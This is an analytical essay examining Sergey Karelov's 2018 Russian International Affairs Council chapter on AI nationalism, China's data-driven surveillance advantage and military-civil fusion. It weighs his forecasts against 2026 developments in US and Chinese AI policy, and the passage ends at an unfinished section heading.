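# Sergey Karelov on China, AI surveillance and digital authoritarianism

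## Who Sergey Karelov is and what he has written about China

Sergey Vladimirovich Karelov is a Russian IT entrepreneur and commentator who writes about science, technology and society under the title "Малоизвестное интересное" ("Little-known and interesting"). He writes about China mainly as a competitor in artificial intelligence. He has argued that governments now put national advantage in AI ahead of international cooperation, and that other states will copy the way China combines government and private business. He expects the resulting race between China and the United States to end either in a major war or, less probably, in an AI beyond human control. He also takes seriously the idea that mass data collection gives authoritarian states an advantage.

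Karelov set out these views in a signed 2018 chapter for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. The account of his position below relies mainly on that chapter, so it reflects his views in autumn 2018, four years before ChatGPT. He may have changed his mind since.

### Career and publications

*Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта* ("International and social consequences of the use of artificial intelligence technologies"), by Karelov, Karlyuk and colleagues (2018), describes Karelov as the founder and chief technology officer of Witology and the chairman of the League of Independent IT Experts. Witology sold crowdsourcing to businesses. According to *Sergey Karelov*, a brief profile on the investors' data site Zonebourse, he and Alexander Oslon founded the company in Moscow on 7 April 2010, and its services included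 collecting public feedback on large projects. The profile also lists posts at IBM and at Silicon Graphics, an American maker of high-performance computers.

Karelov describes Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor, as a former colleague at Silicon Graphics and one of the people best informed about the AI contest between China and the United States. The Zonebourse profile supports the claim that both men worked at the company, but does not show that their time there overlapped. Karelov quotes Lee once, without a reference, so a reader cannot tell whether the words come from print or from conversation.

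The series title "Малоизвестное интересное" appears in a footnote to Karelov's chapter, where he cites his own article on the blogging platform Medium. According to its full name, the series offers stories, analysis and annotations "at the junction of science, technology, business and society", which suggests it is meant for general readers more than specialists. In the article he wrote that robot swarms had confirmed a prediction by the novelist Stanisław Lem about collective intelligence, and in the chapter he uses it to support a remark about swarms of microdrones disabling aircraft carriers. His popular and policy writing therefore share material, and they are also similar in style. Among the chapter's references to defence reports, he tells a joke about a forester who throws out both sides in a fight, and he twice borrows a line from Jack London's hero Smoke Bellew, that nobody has lost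 until somebody has won.

### The 2018 working paper

The council is a non-profit body that writes practical recommendations for Russian ministries and organisations. Its president, the former foreign minister Igor Ivanov, was chief editor of the volume, which came out as Working Paper 44, with 350 printed copies and a free online edition. Five authors wrote a chapter each: Dmitry Sheftelovich surveyed the technology, Anton Kolonin its dangers, Nikolai Markotkin its effect on jobs and Maxim Karlyuk the law and ethics, while Karelov wrote "ИИ-национализм и ИИ-национализация" ("AI nationalism and AI nationalisation"), on pages 22 to 41. A notice at the front states that the opinions are the authors' own and may differ from the council's, so the chapter should not be read as a statement of Russian policy.

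By Karelov's count, the number of countries with a declared national AI strategy had more than tripled since 2017. He compared the more than twenty strategies that governments had published by the end of August 2018 and found two common trends. He calls the first AI nationalism, a term from an essay that the investor Ian Hogarth had published that June, and he uses it to mean a national strategy that puts the country's own economic and military interests above cooperation. The second, AI nationalisation, is Karelov's own term for merging the resources and goals of the state and private AI companies to gain national advantage, though the companies can stay in private hands.

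He writes that he studied all the documents closely and that both trends show clearly in every one. Readers cannot check this, because Karelov does not list the documents or give criteria for deciding that a strategy is nationalist, and he refers readers to someone else's online overview for the details of each country. He describes the Japanese and British strategies at greatest length, but mostly covers their form. Japan's is 25 pages long and sets out three phases of development up to 2030. Britain's includes a 180-page House of Lords report, supported by 1,581 pages of written evidence and 423 pages of oral evidence.

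The claim covers more than twenty countries, but a few pages later Karelov names only five that had announced a course of AI nationalism "in one form or another": China, the United States, India, Britain and France. His evidence for Britain is that it had opened an AI laboratory within its defence research agency and hoped to join American military AI programmes, but wanting to join an ally's programme is an odd example of putting national interests above cooperation. He probably found a real change of tone in the strategies of several large military powers and generalised it to every country.

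### What Karelov asserts, reports and forecasts

The chapter mixes Karelov's own claims with other people's and with guesses about the future, so readers can easily credit him with more than he wrote. The two trends are his own finding. He also plainly states that every country except the United States and China is already an outsider in the AI race, and that any democracy ends when its government declares a high level of threat to national security.

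Elsewhere Karelov repeats other people's opinions. He writes that "quite a few experts" predict Chinese authoritarianism will defeat American democracy in AI within a decade at most. The harshest remarks about Silicon Valley engineers who refuse military work come from Sandro Gaycken, whom he describes as a senior adviser to NATO.

Most of his forecasts are in a short section that he labels as a forecast. He predicts that globalisation may stop altogether. He names war and an uncontrolled AI as the possible ends of the race, and considers war much more likely. He gives no dates or probabilities. He acknowledges that the qualities supposed to make AI decisive in world politics are largely hypothetical, and reflect the expectations of soldiers and politicians who assume that progress will continue at its current pace. He adds that the two trends will at some point sustain themselves even if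 the technology disappoints, because an arms race has its own inertia.

These kinds of statement are not always easy to tell apart. Karelov attributes the forecast about authoritarianism to experts, but he states its premise, that whoever has more data has most likely won already, in his own voice. Elsewhere he writes that everybody had come to see that China's policy of joining state and business let it nearly catch up with the United States in a few years. He gives no reference for this, although he goes on to cite a study that put China at about half the American level.

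### American evidence about China

Karelov relies mostly on American sources for what he says about China in this chapter. Of its 64 footnotes, two lead to documents in Chinese, both official plans from 2016. Ten lead to publications of the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on the security risks of trade with China. He also draws on the White House, the Pentagon and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. One analyst, Elsa Kania, wrote five of the works he cites. His account of Chinese military thinking comes largely from her, including the idea of *shashoujian*, a "trump card" weapon that lets a weaker side disable a stronger one by striking where it is most vulnerable. Kania's work is expert evidence based on Chinese military texts, and Karelov admires one of her reports for its 334 American and Chinese sources, but it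 still reflects one person's selection of material.

The effect is clearest in his comparison of the two countries' strength in AI. He reproduces an index from *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a 2018 study from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The index averages scores for hardware, data, research and commercial activity, and gives China 17 and the United States 33. Karelov then sets this result aside and uses the commission's material, which put the two countries roughly level. Of nine advanced technologies, the commission's experts put the United States ahead in four, including biotechnology and cloud computing, and China ahead in two, exascale computing and commercial drones. They placed the other three, including AI, in between.

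Karelov considers the Oxford study good but civilian, and prefers the commission because its experts took military factors into account. He lists three: the high priority of unmanned systems in China's weapons planning, its aim of skipping stages of development to surpass the American military, and its wish to use AI to improve "trump card" weapons. These factors describe China's intentions rather than its capabilities in 2018. According to the note under the ranking, the experts judged leadership by such things as the number of companies, share of the world market, research funding, patents and publications, which are civilian measures much like Oxford's. The case for parity is therefore weaker than Karelov makes it, and the Oxford figures remain relevant.

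His picture of Chinese industrial policy has a similar origin, a report on China's "economic aggression" that the White House Office of Trade and Manufacturing Policy published in June 2018, during a trade dispute. Karelov condenses it into a list of what China does to get ahead in AI: it protects its home market, steals intellectual property, presses foreign firms to hand over technology in return for market access, gathers open research and hires talent abroad, and funds investments in promising foreign companies. Some of these practices are ordinary policy in many countries and others are crimes, but Karelov calls them all "THIS". He writes that China's strategy is to go on doing "THIS" at any cost, while America's is to prevent it. He includes no Chinese reply to the charges.

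None of this makes him a spokesman for Washington. He ends the chapter with a sour remark that many influential Americans already believe an AI war with China has begun and need only persuade everybody else. His sources are excellent for that point, since memoranda, hearings and strategy papers are direct evidence of what officials in Washington feared in 2018. They are less good evidence of what China was doing. They also direct attention to weapons and trade. The chapter hardly mentions Chinese citizens and has no passage on cameras, censorship or social credit.

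### Military-civil fusion, social credit and digital authoritarianism

Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is China's national strategy of combining civilian and military resources in technology, so that a commercial advance in image recognition, for example, can serve the armed forces. Karelov treats it as the model that others will copy. His account comes from a report by Greg Levesque and Mark Stokes for the research firm Pointe Bello, but he defines the strategy more loosely than its name suggests, as a fusion of the interests and resources of private business and the state. By that definition, a government that subsidises a civilian AI laboratory could count as an imitator even if the laboratory has no link to its army.

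The social credit system is a set of national and local schemes that record whether people and companies obey laws and meet obligations, and reward or penalise them. Naumenko and Sekretareva, in *Китайская система социального кредита* ("The Chinese social credit system"), describe it as a digital technology for rating reliability, including that of public organisations and state institutions. They say its purpose is to encourage honest and law-abiding behaviour and so raise trust in Chinese society. This definition covers the system's stated aim but not how the schemes work in practice. ChinaTalk (2018) published an article on misconceptions about the system, which still persist according to a note added later.

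In his chapter of the 2018 working paper, Kolonin warns on page 20 that China's social credit system is an experiment on the scale of a civilisation, with consequences nobody yet understands. His footnote cites a Carnegie Moscow Center commentary called "Большой брат 2.0. Как Китай строит цифровую диктатуру" ("Big Brother 2.0: How China is building a digital dictatorship"). Neither the warning nor the phrase "digital dictatorship" is evidence of Karelov's view, since his own chapter begins two pages later.

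Digital authoritarianism is the wider term for a state's use of digital technology to watch, censor and control its population. Some writers use the term digital totalitarianism, meaning control that reaches all of life. That claim needs stronger evidence, because a government can censor heavily and still leave much of daily life alone. Censorship is the clearest current example of digital authoritarianism. Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, writes that it spans the public and private domains in China and that powerful AI systems now enable it. Schneier, in *Chinese Surveillance and AI*, quotes a summary of the report "The Party's AI" that describes China as already the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology.

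Russian scholars often use more neutral terms than "digital authoritarianism". Kabirova (2025), of the Russian foreign ministry's university in Moscow, writes of "digital control" and examines its effects on political stability, national sovereignty and public order. These are a government's concerns, whereas "digital authoritarianism" starts from the perspective of the people under control. Karelov's chapter fits neither approach very well. He comes closest to the subject when he writes about the advantage a state can gain over its rivals by collecting a great deal of data.

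## Surveillance, data and the claim that authoritarian rule wins at AI

Karelov bases his case for a Chinese victory in AI on the amount of data each country collects. He starts from Kai-Fu Lee's remark that AI has had only one fundamental innovation, deep learning, and that all current work just adapts it to particular uses. In deep learning, a program made of many layers of simple calculating units learns from examples, so nobody has to write out the rules. Karelov adds that deep learning needs as much data as possible, that China has already collected four times as much as the United States, and that the gap is growing. He concludes that whoever has more data has most likely won already.

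He gives no source for the fourfold figure and does not say what kind of data it covers. The figure is close to the ratio between the two countries' populations, which may be where it comes from.

The weakest step in the argument is the move from "deep learning needs data" to "more data wins", which holds only if data is the scarce ingredient. In his chapter of the working paper by Karelov and colleagues, Sheftelovich puts faster computers first and data second among the reasons for recent progress. A top desktop processor performed 1.4 billion operations a second in 2001, he writes, and its successor in 2011 performed 120 billion. By then a graphics card for video games could perform 675 billion. He also stresses that people had to digitise and classify texts, photographs and recordings by hand before programs could learn from them. By that reasoning, people would have to classify an archive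 of unlabelled camera footage before it was useful for training.

Sheftelovich's example of machine translation raises another difficulty. Google's translator learns from a huge store of texts with the same meaning in different languages, and its users add to that store. A company can therefore gather data far outside its home country. Karelov accepts this later in his own chapter, where he describes European countries trying to avoid becoming data suppliers to the United States.

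Karelov cites two sources for the ten-year forecast of a Chinese victory that he reports from experts. One is a press release from the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission about China's advanced weapons, and the other is an opinion article by T. C. Linn in the *San Francisco Chronicle*. These are weak support for a claim about expert opinion. Ten years from autumn 2018 is autumn 2028, so the forecast has not yet failed.

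### How much data would have to matter

Karelov reproduces the Oxford index and then sets it aside, but it can be used as a rough check on the argument. Each score is an average of percentage shares of a world total.

| Component | What it measures | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production (2015); funding for makers of programmable chips (2017) | 5.8 | 46.2 |
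| Data | Mobile-phone users (2016) | 20 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; share of a leading AI conference (2015) | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial activity | AI companies; investment in AI companies (2012–2016); investment in AI start-ups (2017) | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | | 17 | 33 |

Data is the only component on which China leads, although it was also ahead of the United States on start-up investment in 2017, with 48% against 38%. The index gives all four components equal weight. China leads by 14.5 points on data but trails by about 25 points on the average of the other three, with 16.2 against 41.5. If data counted for more and the other three shared the remaining weight equally, the two countries would draw level only when data carried about 64% of the total weight.

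China would still trail on Karelov's fourfold figure. With equal weights, the United States would lead by 36 to 32 even if the two countries held all the world's data, with 80% in China and 20% in the United States.

These sums cannot show how much data matters, because equal weighting was a choice and the number of phone users is a crude measure. A democracy with 1.4 billion phone users would get the same score, so China's lead on this measure reflects the size of its population rather than its form of government. To show that authoritarian rule helps, Karelov would need evidence that Chinese companies can use data that a democracy would withhold from them, and that this data improves their systems.

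Karelov prefers the commission's finding of rough parity to the index, but that finding does not test the data argument. The commission's experts based their ranking on hearings in March 2017 and other research, and their criteria did not include how much data each country held. Even if China and the United States were level in 2017, the ranking is not evidence that data was the cause. The experts also placed AI in a broad middle group, so a reader cannot tell how close the two countries were.

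Karelov's better evidence of Chinese strength is a chart showing that China had published more papers on deep learning than any other country every year since 2014. But this output is a sign of trained researchers and funding more than of mass data collection.

### The race in 2026

At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models are some months behind, though China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Karelov was right to treat China as a close rival. The Oxford index measured resources, not finished models, so a lag of some months does not refute it. But a reader who took "half the American level" literally would have underestimated China. The prediction that the country with more data would win has been less accurate, since China has not overtaken the United States.

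Hardware seems to have held China back more than any shortage of data. According to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by a Berlin institute that studies China, the United States has imposed broad export controls to hinder Chinese progress in AI, partly out of concern about military uses. The controls cover advanced chips, and hardware was China's lowest score in the Oxford index. The United States would gain little from restricting chips if a country could make up for them with more data.

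China's supposed abundance of data also seems less of an advantage for training a general model, one that can write, translate and program. A former dean of electronics engineering and computer science at Peking University has put Chinese data at only 1.3% of the world's datasets for large models. Such models learn mainly from text, much of it on the public internet, where American and Chinese companies can both collect it.

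The police need other kinds of data. Human Rights Watch's *China's Bumbling Police State* (2018) describes checkpoints in Xinjiang, in western China, where some machines recognise people by their identity cards or faces and also take identifying information from their electronic devices. The police can use these records to connect a person to a phone and a place, but the records would be of very little use for training a model to write software or prove a theorem.

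Karelov's argument is most plausible for face recognition, where camera images can be used both for surveillance and to train AI. MERICS calls the Chinese computer-vision firms SenseTime and Megvii household names, but even here it credits government support and global links for their success, so data was at most one cause among several.

### Control at home

A government can use AI against its own population without leading the AI race. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that Alexander Bastrykin, the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, announced that biometric analysis software lets investigators process terabytes of video quickly and identify hundreds of suspects. The committee also uses AI to look for people it suspects of "extremist" activity. Bastrykin has an interest in making the software sound effective, and it is impossible to tell from a count of suspects how many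 identifications were wrong. Still, Russia's investigators evidently find the technology useful, even though the country is well behind both leaders in AI.

China collects data for this purpose on a much larger scale. Weber (2025) wrote *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* for the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation funded mostly by Congress. Weber writes that China stands out for its effort to gather unprecedented types and volumes of data for social control, from public and private sources at home and abroad. Much of the report is about what four technologies could do for the Chinese state as they develop, so it is stronger evidence of what Beijing wants than of how much control it has.

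"The Party's AI", the report that Schneier draws attention to, covers the four areas in which the Communist Party expanded its use of advanced AI fastest between 2023 and 2025. That choice suits a study of growth, but it would give an exaggerated picture of AI use across the Chinese government as a whole.

AI censorship depends less on mass data collection than Karelov's argument might suggest. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text to give it general abilities, then adjust its answers with a far smaller set of examples. A state that can make companies adjust the answers can therefore censor a model that learned mostly from foreign text. Chinese officials also worry about the training text, and the Ministry of State Security has warned that "poisoned data" could mislead public opinion. If the state restricts what developers may use because of this worry, authoritarian rule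 could leave Chinese companies with less training data.

In December 2018, a few months after Karelov finished his chapter, Human Rights Watch wrote that it had gathered evidence that Xi Jinping was building a "digital totalitarian state", but that Beijing would not find it easy to control people's everyday lives. Sheftelovich notes in his chapter that a pair of harmless-looking glasses could then fool face recognition, and that programs struggled with anything that did not fit the categories in their training data. AI has improved greatly since then, so these faults are a poor guide to what Chinese police can do now. But better recognition software would not by itself join up the work of separate agencies, or mean that the state controls all of daily life.

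Social credit is one of the weaker examples of such total control, though it is often the first people give. The separate schemes are not combined into a single score for every citizen. Naumenko and Sekretareva trace the system's development from earlier forms of social scoring in China. Some of its best-known penalties fall on people who have not paid court-ordered debts, and keeping a list of debtors does not require AI.

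## Why Karelov expected other states to copy China

Besides data, Karelov saw a second advantage in how the Chinese state works with private business. He expected other governments to copy this approach because they had seen it succeed and were afraid of losing.

### AI nationalism and AI nationalisation

In his chapter of the working paper he wrote with colleagues, Karelov defines each trend as a break with a principle that developed countries had seemed to take for granted. Under AI nationalism, a country gives up international cooperation, including open platforms, a global division of labour and the free movement of talent, in favour of its own economic and military interests.

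AI nationalisation breaks with the separation of state and business. The state and private companies pool their resources, introduce AI innovations at the same pace, and redirect their strategic goals towards winning economic, geopolitical and military advantages for the state.

AI nationalism concerns a state's relations with other states, while AI nationalisation concerns its relations with its own companies. A government can do one without the other, so evidence for one trend is not evidence for the other. For example, a government could ban the export of AI models and otherwise leave its companies alone, or it could run joint laboratories with them and share the results with allies.

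### Why governments turn to AI nationalism

Karelov gives two reasons for the rise of AI nationalism. The first is that governments expect an enormous amount from AI. They expect it to make almost every industry more efficient, as electricity did. Soldiers expect new weapons technology comparable to stealth aircraft, and much better systems for following and directing a battle. Some also hope AI could get around nuclear deterrence, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could retaliate. Karelov compares this hope to the cowboy's rule that the main thing is to shoot faster than your opponent.

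He calls these expectations largely hypothetical, but that does little to weaken his argument, because a defence ministry that believes a rival may escape deterrence will spend money to prevent it, whether or not escape is possible.

His other reason is technological entanglement, the cross-border ties among companies, investors and researchers in technologies with both civilian and military uses. The term comes from a 2018 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Karelov asks how the United States can keep its lead when the private companies that drive its technology are so closely tied to China. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had set up AI laboratories in China and was hiring thousands of Chinese specialists. Chinese investors owned large stakes in promising Silicon Valley companies, and thousands of Chinese students attended the best American universities.

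Karelov calls military-civil fusion the decisive turn in this process, presumably because American help to a Chinese company could then reach the Chinese army. He expected governments to respond by protecting "national champions" and by restricting AI exports, patents, open research, mergers, investment and the movement of talent. By 2026, both the United States and China were restricting AI exports, as he expected. But he does not take into account that entanglement also gives governments a reason to hold back, because a country that cuts off foreign researchers and investors loses their work and money.

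The five countries that he puts in the lead (China, the United States, India, Britain and France) had all announced military AI programmes by the end of August 2018. The French defence minister, Florence Parly, had announced a sharp rise in spending on AI for future weapons, to $1.83 billion, and India's defence ministry had commissioned an AI roadmap from Tata Sons, the holding company of the Tata group. According to Karelov, all five had also declared three policies in some form:

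- keeping the economic and military advantages of being early in AI;
- preventing others from copying new AI technologies, above all those that any country at a similar level could easily reproduce;
- weakening the incentives for international trade that spread AI around the world.

Karelov gives no reference for these policies. The French and Indian examples show governments investing in military AI, which a country can do while still trading freely in civilian AI, so they are poor evidence for the policies on copying and trade.

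### The argument for nationalisation

Karelov's reasoning about nationalisation is short, and has four steps:

1. By joining the goals and resources of the state and private business, China almost caught up with the United States within a few years.
2. Other governments are afraid of falling behind.
3. They therefore have no choice but to take the same path.
4. Companies and engineers will resist, but a democracy can overrule them once it declares a high level of threat to national security.

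He expects leaders and outsiders alike to start by building joint civilian and military complexes to develop AI.

His main example of resistance is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, an American military programme that used deep learning to classify drone images. Karelov describes it as the first such system in operational use, in Iraq. About 4,000 of Google's 85,000 employees, fewer than 5%, signed a petition against building "warfare technology". This small minority helped change the company's policy, and on 1 June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

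Karelov then quotes two replies. Gregory Allen, of the Center for a New American Security, argued in *Nature* five days after Google's announcement that the armed forces would inevitably adopt AI, as they had adopted electricity, and that they needed talented researchers to help them stay within ethical limits. Karelov makes Allen sound more sweeping than he was in the Russian chapter, where Allen urges Google's engineers to take part in national security projects and not avoid them. In the English version, the Russian International Affairs Council's *AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead*, Allen asks them "to engage in select national-security projects, not to shun them all", which leaves an engineer free to refuse a particular project.

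Sandro Gaycken, the NATO adviser, was much harsher. He called the developers naive hippies and said the CIA should force them. He also wanted start-ups to become part of large corporations, where they would have the data to build good AI, and warned that authoritarian states could simply compel their best scientists to work for the military.

Karelov presents all this as a quick exchange in the summer of 2018, but he gets one date wrong. He writes that 116 AI specialists supported Google in August with a letter asking the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons, though his own footnotes date the letter to August 2017, long before Google's announcement. Elon Musk, the founders of DeepMind and others did sign a pledge against such weapons after the announcement, in July 2018. The opposition to military AI was real, but less of it was a response to Maven than Karelov suggests.

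He ends with a comparison to Stalin's *sharashki*, laboratories in the Soviet camp system where imprisoned scientists and engineers worked for the state. He writes that it is hard to imagine the United States with start-ups working for giant corporations, corporations working for the military, and specialists working wherever the military tells them to, but that the Soviet Union was like that and China is now.

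This is a poor description of China. Karelov's only support for it is Gaycken's general remark about authoritarian states. His own examples of entanglement count against it, since specialists whom the army could send anywhere would not have been free to join Alphabet or study in California. The comparison also uses the idea of nationalisation very broadly. Karelov treats sharing a laboratory with a private company and running a prison laboratory as stages of the same process, although a government that does the first is far from doing the second.

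Karelov thinks that whether the United States can introduce such practices will depend only on the level of threat. In the Russian version of the text, democracy ends where somebody declares a high level of threat, whereas in the Russian International Affairs Council's English version it ends where a high level of danger begins. The Russian wording is more cynical and fits Karelov's closing remark that influential Americans need only persuade everyone else that the AI war has started.

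### Did fusion cause China's progress?

Karelov has no evidence that fusion caused China's rise. The report he cites on fusion is, judging by its title, about the foreign expansion of China's defence industry. His chapter also gives other explanations for the rise: China collected more data, acquired foreign technology by both fair and unfair means, and benefited from American laboratories and universities. If China rose mainly by learning from the leader, other countries would not gain much by copying its institutions, and the United States would gain least because it was the leader.

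A fairer test would compare countries whose governments have great power over business with countries whose governments have less. Russia fits Karelov's argument poorly. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, the first reason Kiselev (2026) gives for the country's weakness is the concentration of political power in a small circle. Russia's economy is also much smaller than China's, so the case does not prove that fusion fails, but it does show that a state's power over its companies is not enough to make it competitive in AI. American companies were ahead in 2018, when Google was turning down military work, and they are still ahead.

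China's more recent success also has commercial causes. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) attributes the spread of Chinese models abroad since early 2025 to lower prices and improving capabilities. State support may have helped with both. Still, companies ordinarily compete on price, so fusion is not needed to explain why a company wins foreign customers that way.

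Karelov's point about the fear of falling behind is much better supported, but this fear does not always move governments towards China's model. In May 2026 President Trump was about to sign an executive order on government access to the most capable AI models before their release. According to a June article in Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, the White House cancelled the signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly phoned to object. The most prominent public objection was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. Twelve days later Trump signed a version that gave the government less than the original 90 days of early access.

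Business leaders used fear of China to persuade the government to change its policy and leave companies alone. Karelov expected the same fear to give the state more control over business.

### Google and the Pentagon after Maven

Google later dropped its refusal to do military work. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks. Wang Zhicheng (2026), in a Chinese account of a BBC investigation, writes that Google's contract allows the use of its models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract also states that nobody should use the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection signed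 similar contracts.

Some employees protested again. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned in October over current military contracts, not speculative fears of an AI apocalypse, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left the same month, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop the deal from inside the company. Senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, but it then quietly signed.

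This is Karelov's most successful forecast about companies. He expected them to resist military work and the resistance to fail, as it did at Google. But the contracts fit ordinary defence procurement about as well as they fit nationalisation. American companies have sold technology to the armed forces for generations, and most kept their own commercial goals. Karelov's definition of nationalisation also requires a company to redirect its strategy towards the interests of the state, and a contract with one customer does not show that.

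The employees also kept the right to refuse. Liguori and Kirsch resigned and spoke to journalists, although Liguori did so despite restrictions in her contract and said people at Google were afraid of retaliation.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic comes closer to what Gaycken wanted. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank in Cairo, Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk", which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

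A state that punishes a supplier for setting conditions is trying to change the company's goals as well as buy its product. Karelov's forecast explains this behaviour, which goes beyond ordinary procurement. But the dispute went to two federal courts, and Anthropic was not among the eight companies in May. The government had put heavy pressure on the company without achieving the merger of aims that Karelov calls nationalisation.

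### American control over new models

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June explicitly stated that it did not create a mandatory licence for AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Officials worried about hacking, because Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, but Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had to withdraw both models from the public until 1 July.

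OpenAI was more cautious with its next release, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it initially limited access on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The government approved a broad launch in early July. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default, according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk intelligence company RANE.

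Several observers say the result is effectively a licensing system. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for Lawfare, notes that the government has not published the framework that followed from the order, so outsiders do not know which models it covers or who may read it. Conner also wrote the article for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, so the two articles give one person's view. But in June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank with different politics, had already called the order an involuntary licensing regime.

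Licensing differs from fusion because governments require licences to sell medicines and aircraft without merging their goals with those of the manufacturers. In this case the state also restricted its own companies. RANE warned that the limits could slow American innovation and let Chinese rivals win, the opposite of what the governments Karelov describes are trying to achieve.

The June controls fit AI nationalism a little better, since they kept an advanced technology from foreigners, but concern about hacking explains them at least as well. Two facts weaken the nationalist reading. Axios reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who imposed the controls, was soon discussing wider access to advanced models on the sidelines of a G7 summit. The August framework also leaves out open models, including China's Kimi K3 and Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means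 for China* (2026).

Washington could also come to resemble Beijing by vetting AI models before release. In May the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that a government with this power can extract concessions from the companies, including limits on speech, and compared it with the Chinese government's veto over AI products. The danger is serious, but it concerns censorship, and a country could copy China's veto without copying its military-civil fusion.

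The episode is better evidence for Karelov's claim that democratic limits give way. Just Security, another American site on law and security, argued that the administration could not lawfully require licences without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop it if it tried. The Commerce Department used export-control powers instead. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, reported serious doubts that these powers were meant to cover AI models, and said that laboratories would now have to stay wary of government action. So the administration invoked national security and obtained, for a few weeks, something it probably could not have ordered directly.

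Democracy does not necessarily end at that point. Karelov was right that a security threat loosens legal limits, but he wrote as if it removed them. Business leaders had already weakened the order, several senators demanded information about the framework, and critics from left and right publicly attacked it. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

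### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, as part of a wider revision of its export catalogue. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. It would also prohibit exports of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.

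AsiaOne reports that the rules would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Exporters had to register certain transfers immediately, without waiting for the final rules. In July, Chinese officials had also discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

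These proposals match Karelov's prediction of limits on AI exports. They are also the clearest 2026 example of the policy against copying that he described, because they aim to keep core technology in China while its companies continue to sell services abroad. Other parts of the draft look like ordinary regulation. Most states restrict exports of defence technology, and the commerce ministry said that one purpose was to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry calls the revision routine and not directed at any country. The ministry would probably say this whether or not it was true, so its statement does not establish the purpose of the revision.

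The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Karelov expected governments to guard the technologies that others could most easily reproduce. Open models are among the easiest AI systems to reproduce, since anyone can download them, but China would still let its companies give them away.

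The draft also complicates his expectation that other states would copy China. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China well before Beijing proposed these rules for AI, so in export controls, at least, China seems to have followed the American example.

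## The US–China race, the countries left behind and how it could end

In his chapter of the working paper he wrote with colleagues, Karelov says the United States and China are about level in the race and no other country can compete with them. He calls their strategies diametrically opposed. He says China will continue its disputed practices whatever the consequences, and the United States will do all it can to hinder it. His list of those practices, which includes protecting the home market, stealing intellectual property and investing abroad, comes from the White House trade office, so it is one side's account of the dispute.

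He also cites another American, Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. In July 2018, Atkinson accused China of theft, forced transfers, massive subsidies and manipulation of technical standards. He wrote that the United States' only important goal in technology trade was to end these policies.

Other parts of Karelov's chapter show that the United States was trying to speed up its own AI development as well as slow China's, although his contrast makes American strategy look purely obstructive. On 31 July 2018 a White House memorandum named AI first among three national technology priorities, ahead of quantum information science and supercomputing, and gave all three the highest priority in federal agencies' budgets. James Mattis, then defence secretary, had urged President Trump to create a national AI strategy.

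The United States can hinder China only as long as China needs what the United States can withhold. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Chinese policymakers have an incentive to make their semiconductor supply chain fully self-reliant and to lower costs through more efficient computing. Brookings also considers the idea of a single race too simple because the United States leads in software and AI agents, while China leads in physical AI, such as robots. Each country could stay ahead in its own field for years, leaving the race with no clear finish line.

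### "Trump card" weapons

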